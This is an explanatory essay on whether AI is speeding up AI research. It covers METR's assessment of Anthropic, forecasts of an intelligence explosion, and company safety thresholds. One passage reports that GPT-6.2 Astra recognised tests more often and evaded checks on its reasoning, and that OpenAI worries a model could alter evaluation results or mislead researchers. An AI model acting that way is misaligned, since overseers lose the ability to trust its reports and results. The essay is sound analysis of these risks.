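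OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, the intern needs a lot of supervision. Among tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of those that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably need even more help with tasks that take days. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. This may have removed many of the open-ended tasks, where success is hardest to judge.

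OpenAI also reports that its agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, if thirty agents all spend a day on the same bad idea, they add thirty agent-days to the total.

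### Engineering or insight?

An agent with insight, meaning a theory that predicts which changes will work, wouldn't need 150 attempts. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study mostly took a known method and searched for a good version of it. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own answers after removing the sycophantic ones, which builds on a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

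The agents produced more original methods when the researchers required it. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any method that wasn't novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. But originality didn't reliably lead to a better method. In open-ended tests of behaviour, the more novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

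Human researchers often lack insight in this sense too. On three of the seven faults, none of the experts' ideas improved every benchmark without damaging the model's other abilities. That standard was hard to meet without testing, but the result suggests that people also can't predict very well which training methods will work. Yudkowsky's threshold is doing AI theory as human researchers try to do it, and much of their work is also informed trial and error. The threshold is therefore lower than a complete theory of neural networks, and the agents are closer to it than their lack of theory suggests.

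The question about tables of data comes closest to testing AI theory. The agent had to justify its alarm theoretically and explain why the idea depended on the special workings of these networks. It couldn't find such an explanation and wrongly took its failure as evidence that none existed, although the original researchers had submitted an answer.

Trial and error also becomes less practical when experiments are long. On one processor, 150 training runs take about three days if each lasts half an hour, but more than a year if each lasts three days. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with faults that appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. As future work, they propose training a model to forecast whether a method will work before anyone tries it. A model that did this reliably would have much of what insight requires.

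Anthropic argues that AI may not need this kind of insight to drive progress. Ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. Claude is already good at much of that. Anthropic's argument is close to Hanson's view that improvement comes from thousands of small insights. If it's right, AI systems could do most AI research well before they understand AI theory, and any jump at Yudkowsky's threshold would be smaller.

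## Has AI research sped up, and did it do so suddenly?

If AI systems already do much of the trial and error in AI research, the research should be moving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that it is. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

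### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The group held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods over the years, staff numbers, training compute, surveys of each team, and spending on AI agents.

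"About twice as fast" is a judgement that covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement behind it uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. dprkay (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's chart, gives the recent rate as 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, so the earlier rate must have been about 15.

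The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. When METR made other choices in the analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the other developers' scores muddles the comparison.

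### Ruling out compute and crediting AI

A company can speed up without any help from AI if it starts to increase its training compute faster. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points to an index. A company that triples its compute every year then gains a steady rate of about 14 points a year. To double that rate through compute alone, it would have to multiply its compute by nine every year.

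METR had Anthropic's training compute figures for many areas of Anthropic's work and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. This is METR's firmest claim about causes, and probably the easiest to check for anyone with the figures, which Anthropic has not published.

Better methods, better data and more staff could still explain the acceleration, and AI may have helped with any of them. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this figure substantially uncertain and published no calculation behind it. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI's contribution has grown since then, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

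The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI caused about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. So METR's central figures imply that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, but that AI alone would have sped it up by only about 70%.

AI's real contribution could be larger. METR explains in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Something else would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. If Anthropic's researchers would have slowed down without AI, AI had to offset that slowdown before it could speed up research.

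Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" there.

### From faster staff to faster research

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had given an average of about half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

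Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) still infers from this rise that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. But he assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

In a simple model, eight times the code can mean twice the research. Suppose a 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of 1%. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by a factor of only 1.6.

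A controlled experiment would be better evidence than polls or counts, and METR has tried to run one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Its first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. METR began a larger trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These were probably the developers AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimated how much AI helps. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. For these reasons, it doesn't trust the second trial's results.

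Even a perfect measure of uplift would not give the speed of research, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI were as useful as having Anthropic's employees do everything at four times their normal speed, including meetings and thinking, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The table extends that estimate to other staff speeds, assuming that each doubling of staff speed multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor.

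| Speed of all staff work | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.75 times |
| 5.6 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.7 times |

If the twelvefold gain were real and applied to everything the staff do, the speed of progress would be near the top of METR's range. By the same calculation, staff would have to do all their work nearly four times as fast for AI to have raised the speed of progress to 1.7 times the old rate. Redwood Research thought a fourfold gain from Mythos very unlikely. Anthropic's newer internal models may have brought the gain closer to fourfold. Otherwise, either METR's figure is too high or research depends more on labour than Redwood Research supposed.

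### How far to trust the doubling

METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it disagreed about what it meant.

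Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he thought that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors by providing "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for the central conclusion.

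METR also disclosed facts relevant to its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and so stood to gain from looking fast, but its published estimates were lower than METR's.

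The index is a more serious source of doubt. It contains tasks that a computer can check, and AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than general ability. Models are also approaching full marks on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that publicly released models are quickly getting better at abilities useful for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

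The index could also miss progress. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2, an unreleased model, was only 1.5 points ahead on the index. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. This looks like a large gain in research ability that barely shows up in the index. But the newer Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so a difference of several points on this test may not mean much.

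METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. It may instead have overestimated the acceleration, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. This slow baseline is the most worrying possibility. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points a year is an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45, close to the 1.4 that METR found with all developers' models.

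AI research at Anthropic has very likely sped up, since every version of METR's analysis produced a ratio above one. The evidence that its speed has doubled is much weaker.

### Why other measures give lower figures

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speed-up was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

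In September, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, but did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling. It reported 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The figures also rest on different comparisons. In August, Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains. METR's 1.9 compares the past year with earlier years and includes every cause of the difference. METR guesses that AI alone would account for only about 1.7, so its estimate that research speed had roughly doubled is compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI hadn't doubled it. Anthropic's formal threshold for dramatic acceleration uses a third baseline, the fastest sustained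 progress before AI contributed much. In early November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that it already had. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation.

Epoch AI's public index has stayed close to its trend since 2024. Its best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, far from double the trend of about 14 since September 2024.

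The public index tracks the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind the leader and catches up can double its rate of progress without making the index rise any faster. The index also excludes unreleased models. If Anthropic's fastest progress is in those models, the index won't reflect it until Anthropic or a competitor releases one as good.

Combined figures can also show an acceleration when no individual company has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found in spring 2026 that the revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total revenue would have grown faster even if neither company's growth rate had increased. An index for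 the whole field could likewise seem to accelerate just because a fast company had moved into the lead.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks themselves are the problem. He looked at OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that its AI systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts predicted or METR's benchmark trend implied. Naam concludes that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks, and that the gap between the two is widening.

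Naam's evidence supports METR's warning that progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to other work. It doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because it comes from a different company and covers only a few months. Naam mostly leaves Anthropic out because it hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. An ability can also grow more slowly than a steep forecast and still be accelerating. People tend to give harder tasks to better assistants, which lowers the success rate and can hide an improvement.

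### A step or a steeper slope?

METR's ratio compares average speeds before and after October 2025, so it doesn't show when the change happened. Anthropic's scores could have risen faster throughout the following year, or they could have jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in spring 2026. Zvi accepts that the scores of the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no change of speed before or after it, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay prefers a combination of the two, in which scores jumped at Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before.

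The table shows how the year's gain would be divided under each account, assuming an earlier rate of 15 points a year, a total gain of 29 points, and the arrival of Mythos halfway through the year.

| | First six months | Jump at Mythos | Last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope from October 2025 | 14.5 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Jump only | 7.5 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Jump, then a steeper slope | 7.5 | 9.3 | 12.2 |

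The last column shows why the unreleased models matter. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October, so they fill in the last months of the year. A jump would be enough to explain the data if these models had gained only about 7 points on the first Mythos model, but they seem to have gained more. The other two accounts differ by only about two points in those months, and dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model but differ from it by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Using a different version of what may be the same model can therefore change the score by most of the gap between the two accounts, so a few models aren't enough to tell which is right.

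At 15 points a year, even a jump of 9 points would have been only about seven months of progress, far less than the three years of progress in a week that would clearly count as a discontinuity.

A jump at Mythos Preview would also be poor evidence that AI had begun to improve itself. A model can't speed up its own training, because nobody can use it until at least part of that training has finished, so people working with earlier tools must have produced most of any jump. dprkay's chart treats Mythos as a new family of models, larger than Opus, and the larger size alone might explain a jump. If Mythos helped Anthropic's researchers, the effect should appear in later models, though dprkay expects a fairly long delay.

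The steeper slope could have arrived suddenly or gradually. If one company's speed jumped from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025 and stayed there, while another's rose steadily from 15 to 43 over the next twelve months, both would have gained 29 points by the end of that period. After six months, the first would have gained 14.5 points and the second 11, a difference of 3.5 points that a couple of unusual models could hide. But after twelve months, the second company would be moving almost three times as fast as before and still accelerating, while the first would have had a single speed-up that might go no further.

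METR can't tell from the index alone whether the speed-up is self-reinforcing. It saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress in the following twelve months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

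### More use or more understanding?

Yudkowsky's prediction requires a change at the moment an AI comes to understand AI theory. METR's findings about the causes of the acceleration don't fit this well. The acceleration began in late 2025, when other causes were still important, and AI's share of it has grown since. If AI had crossed a threshold of understanding, it should have become the main cause at about the time progress sped up.

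Anthropic's use of AI also suggests a more ordinary explanation. Its researchers handed much more of their work to Claude between March and August 2026, according to the company's own index of Claude's role. Better assistants that take on more tasks could produce a gradual acceleration of roughly the size METR found, even if no AI has a theory of why its design works.

The redacted material could still contain an important discovery, since Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress and won't reveal exactly what drives the speed-up. Any such discovery could have come from a person, an AI, or the two working together.

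Human researchers have already produced an acceleration of this kind by finding a better way to train models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to historical data on four measures of AI ability, some with steady growth and some with accelerating growth, and checked how well each predicted results it hadn't used for the fit. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and credits it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If an AI made a similar discovery, the measures could accelerate in the same way, so a capability index can't show whether people or an AI made the discovery.

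## What do researchers expect, and what would give warning?

In August and September 2025, shortly before Anthropic's models began to improve faster, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about what would happen if AI automated AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

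Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits. The interviewers had invited 182 people, many of whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" or by asking participants to recommend others. People who think the idea is silly probably haven't written about it and are less likely to spend an hour discussing it. The 20 out of 25 is therefore weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks, and the participants' reasons are more useful than the totals.

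### Sudden or gradual?

Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first helps people write code, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Most of those at the leading companies thought small improvements would be enough to get there. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could remove.

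The interviews include predictions of both gradual and sudden change. One company researcher objected to the belief that "one day somebody will try" self-improvement and get it working, and expected it to be much more gradual. Another described a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge its own answers well enough that human time no longer limits progress. This participant compared what follows to an event horizon, because no one can see past it. This level is a lower threshold than Yudkowsky's, since a model can rank its answers without knowing any AI theory.

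The interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion also covered both fast and slow growth. They told participants that it meant self-sustaining, exponential growth in ability. Ability that grows exponentially could double every week or every ten years, so two people could agree that an explosion was coming but expect it to happen at very different speeds.

Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Their expectation has held up well, since agents in 2026 ran hundreds of experiments competently but gave up on promising ideas too early.

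The participants also suggested milestones that would change their minds, including AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, finish tasks that take a person 40 hours, or make researchers ten times as productive. By May 2026, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, though such estimates are very weak evidence. AI has come close to some of these milestones without setting off an obvious explosion, so either the milestones were poor warning signs or the early part of an explosion looks fairly ordinary.

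### Millions of AI researchers

A year after the interviews, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) set out the case for taking an explosion seriously. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an explosion as an acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less. They consider one possible, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

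They start by calculating how many AI researchers a company could run. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, the leading companies now employ thousands of people.

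This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research and none for its customers. Even then, the 20 million researchers would have to share the computers available for experiments.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. They use figures from Ho and Whitfill, who had complained that the data behind such estimates were weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles, are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of these, the uncertainty range extends below 1, where the feedback would fade.

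These estimates average 1.40 for λ, the exponent for research labour, and 1.01 for β, the exponent for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With these values, each doubling of software's training efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, research is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

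A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times the results. Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged at about 1.4 but makes the acceleration much slower.

| Time after AI takes over all research | Research speed if λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01 | Research speed if both are half as large |
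|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 17 months | 9.5 times | 1.9 times |

In the right-hand column, research takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast. So people who agree that r is 1.4 could still disagree about whether society would have a year and a half or nearly three years to react.

Neither column shows a jump, but the calculation starts from today's pace and so leaves out any immediate gain from adding millions of AI researchers. If they all started within a few weeks and had enough computers for their experiments, research speed could jump at the start and then follow one of these curves.

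Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models get around this by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI that does AI research can do something similar by changing a training program and measuring whether the result improves. Biology, however, often needs slow laboratory work. An intelligence explosion might therefore make AI superhuman at mathematics and AI research long before it became so in other fields.

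### When could AI take over the research?

Some extrapolations that Chan and colleagues call tentative suggest that by mid-2028, AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects. These extrapolations rely on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

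A lot depends on which rate continues. Suppose that in September 2026 an AI could do a task that takes a person one working day. If the length of task it could do doubled every three months, it would reach 128 working days, about half a year of work, by mid-2028, 21 months later. If the length doubled every seven months, it would reach only eight days. The tasks are also tidier than real research.

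Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's index of Claude's role in the company's research. According to Zvi, Todd found that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027 and that it would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This is a weak basis for a forecast because the share of tasks that Claude "leads" can rise much faster than its abilities.

Recent progress has been faster than several informed people expected. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Zvi says METR's estimate of a doubling is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply.

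The forecasts also depend on different assumptions about the feedback, so being wrong about 2026 doesn't settle what happens after full automation. Those who expect an explosion assume that r stays above 1 and that researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments must grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. The academics interviewed tended to doubt the earlier step of full automation, because they thought AI would need new ideas before it could do the whole job.

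### OpenAI's levels

One of the interviewed researchers, a forecaster, pointed out that the more exactly someone defines a line that AI companies shouldn't cross without a major response, the less closely the line matches the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this problem in different ways.

OpenAI mainly assesses individual models. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, describes two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist (which OpenAI calls a leading indicator), or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months (a lagging indicator).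 OpenAI may have changed these definitions since.

The lagging indicator could come too late. In the faster column of the table, research reaches five times today's speed after about 15 months and ten times today's speed less than two months after that. If a company waited to see several months of fivefold speed before declaring the level Critical, its research would already be well past tenfold speed.

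In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was at High for self-improvement, the first model at that level that it had released outside the company. Its smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, didn't reach High. Zvi's review of the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the models, lists five tests. They ask a model to:

- find out why a real OpenAI research experiment failed
- write a faster version of a small routine for an OpenAI chip
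- train a small language model from scratch in less time
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget
- build a model that makes predictions from competition data

Zvi describes the result on the third test as a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly an AI can go from little help with a task to very helpful. The result gives some support for sudden gains, but only on one well-defined task. None of the tests requires the model to choose a research question, so they measure the engineering part of AI research. This matches OpenAI's definition of High, which compares the model to an engineer.

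Tests like these may become less reliable when they matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. OpenAI also worries that a model could alter evaluation results or give researchers misleading accounts of its experiments, which would introduce errors into the records researchers use to spot problems.

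### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic also looks at the pace of its research as a whole. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can reach its threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic doesn't think is close. The other is to "observe or expect" two years of progress in one, under these conditions:

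- The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The last condition is close to a test of whether the feedback sustains itself, which a simple measure of speed leaves out. But a gradual doubling could meet the threshold just as well as a sudden one.

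Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

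The two sides have since moved closer. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, it wrote that the company had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. These statements are compatible, because a company can expect a doubling that its released models don't yet show. The two sides still disagree about when Anthropic met the threshold and whether its forecasts are reliable.

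Outsiders can't judge the forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR says it couldn't publish forecasts for future models. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had promised on 5 November that the company would share its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy.

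Successive versions of the prospectus also show how hard it is to notice an acceleration from inside. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that, by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The monitoring would include using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It could give earlier warning of the next acceleration, provided the AI doing the monitoring is trustworthy.

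### Signs before and after

A capability index can confirm that research has sped up only after it happens, because the research comes before the model being tested. The gain must also be large enough to distinguish from noise, which takes time. At Anthropic's earlier rate of about 15 points a year, a sudden doubling of research speed would take nearly two and a half months to add three extra points, and a much smaller gain would be weak evidence. A tenfold jump would add three extra points in about eight days, but nobody would see them until there was a new model to test.

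Other signs could appear earlier.

| Sign | When it would appear | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets much better at predicting which experiments will work | Before research speeds up | The company, and outsiders in occasional studies |
| Only a few research tasks still need people | Before the steepest rise | Mostly the company |
| Small experiments start to predict large ones reliably | Before compute stops being a bottleneck | The company |
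| Discoveries reach working models in days, not months | As the feedback speeds up | The company |
| The same performance costs much less | After a software improvement | Anyone, for released models |
| Capability scores rise faster | After the research has sped up | Anyone, for released models |

The best early sign for Yudkowsky's claim would be a sudden improvement in an AI's predictions of which changes will work. A laboratory could notice this before it had trained a better model by comparing the predictions with its experimental results. Steady improvement would count against a sudden jump. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which language models already beat human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

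The cost of a given level of performance is one of the few useful signs that anyone can follow. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Cheaper models matter because a company can run more automated researchers on the same computers. But prices also fall when chips improve or a company accepts a smaller profit, so a price cut alone doesn't show that AI has improved the software.

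The more informative signs are mostly private. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in models come from ideas that AI produced. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some measures of how much of the research AI does, but each company chooses its own. Reporting on how far improvements come from AI's ideas would help most in telling whether an acceleration came from AI's insight or from people using better tools.

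Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify what companies must report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures, including how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Economists could use these spending figures to estimate r much better. That would help them judge whether the feedback was likely to grow, before it had visibly done so.

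The need for such reporting depends partly on whether companies release their best research models. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the 2025 interviews, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected them to sell access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders can test a model that it considers High. But much of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic came from models that nobody outside the company could use.

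Outside evaluators with access to a company can see more, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is slow compared with a hard takeoff. To give warning of a change that takes weeks, evaluators would need to already have access, receive new figures every few days, and have permission to publish a warning immediately.
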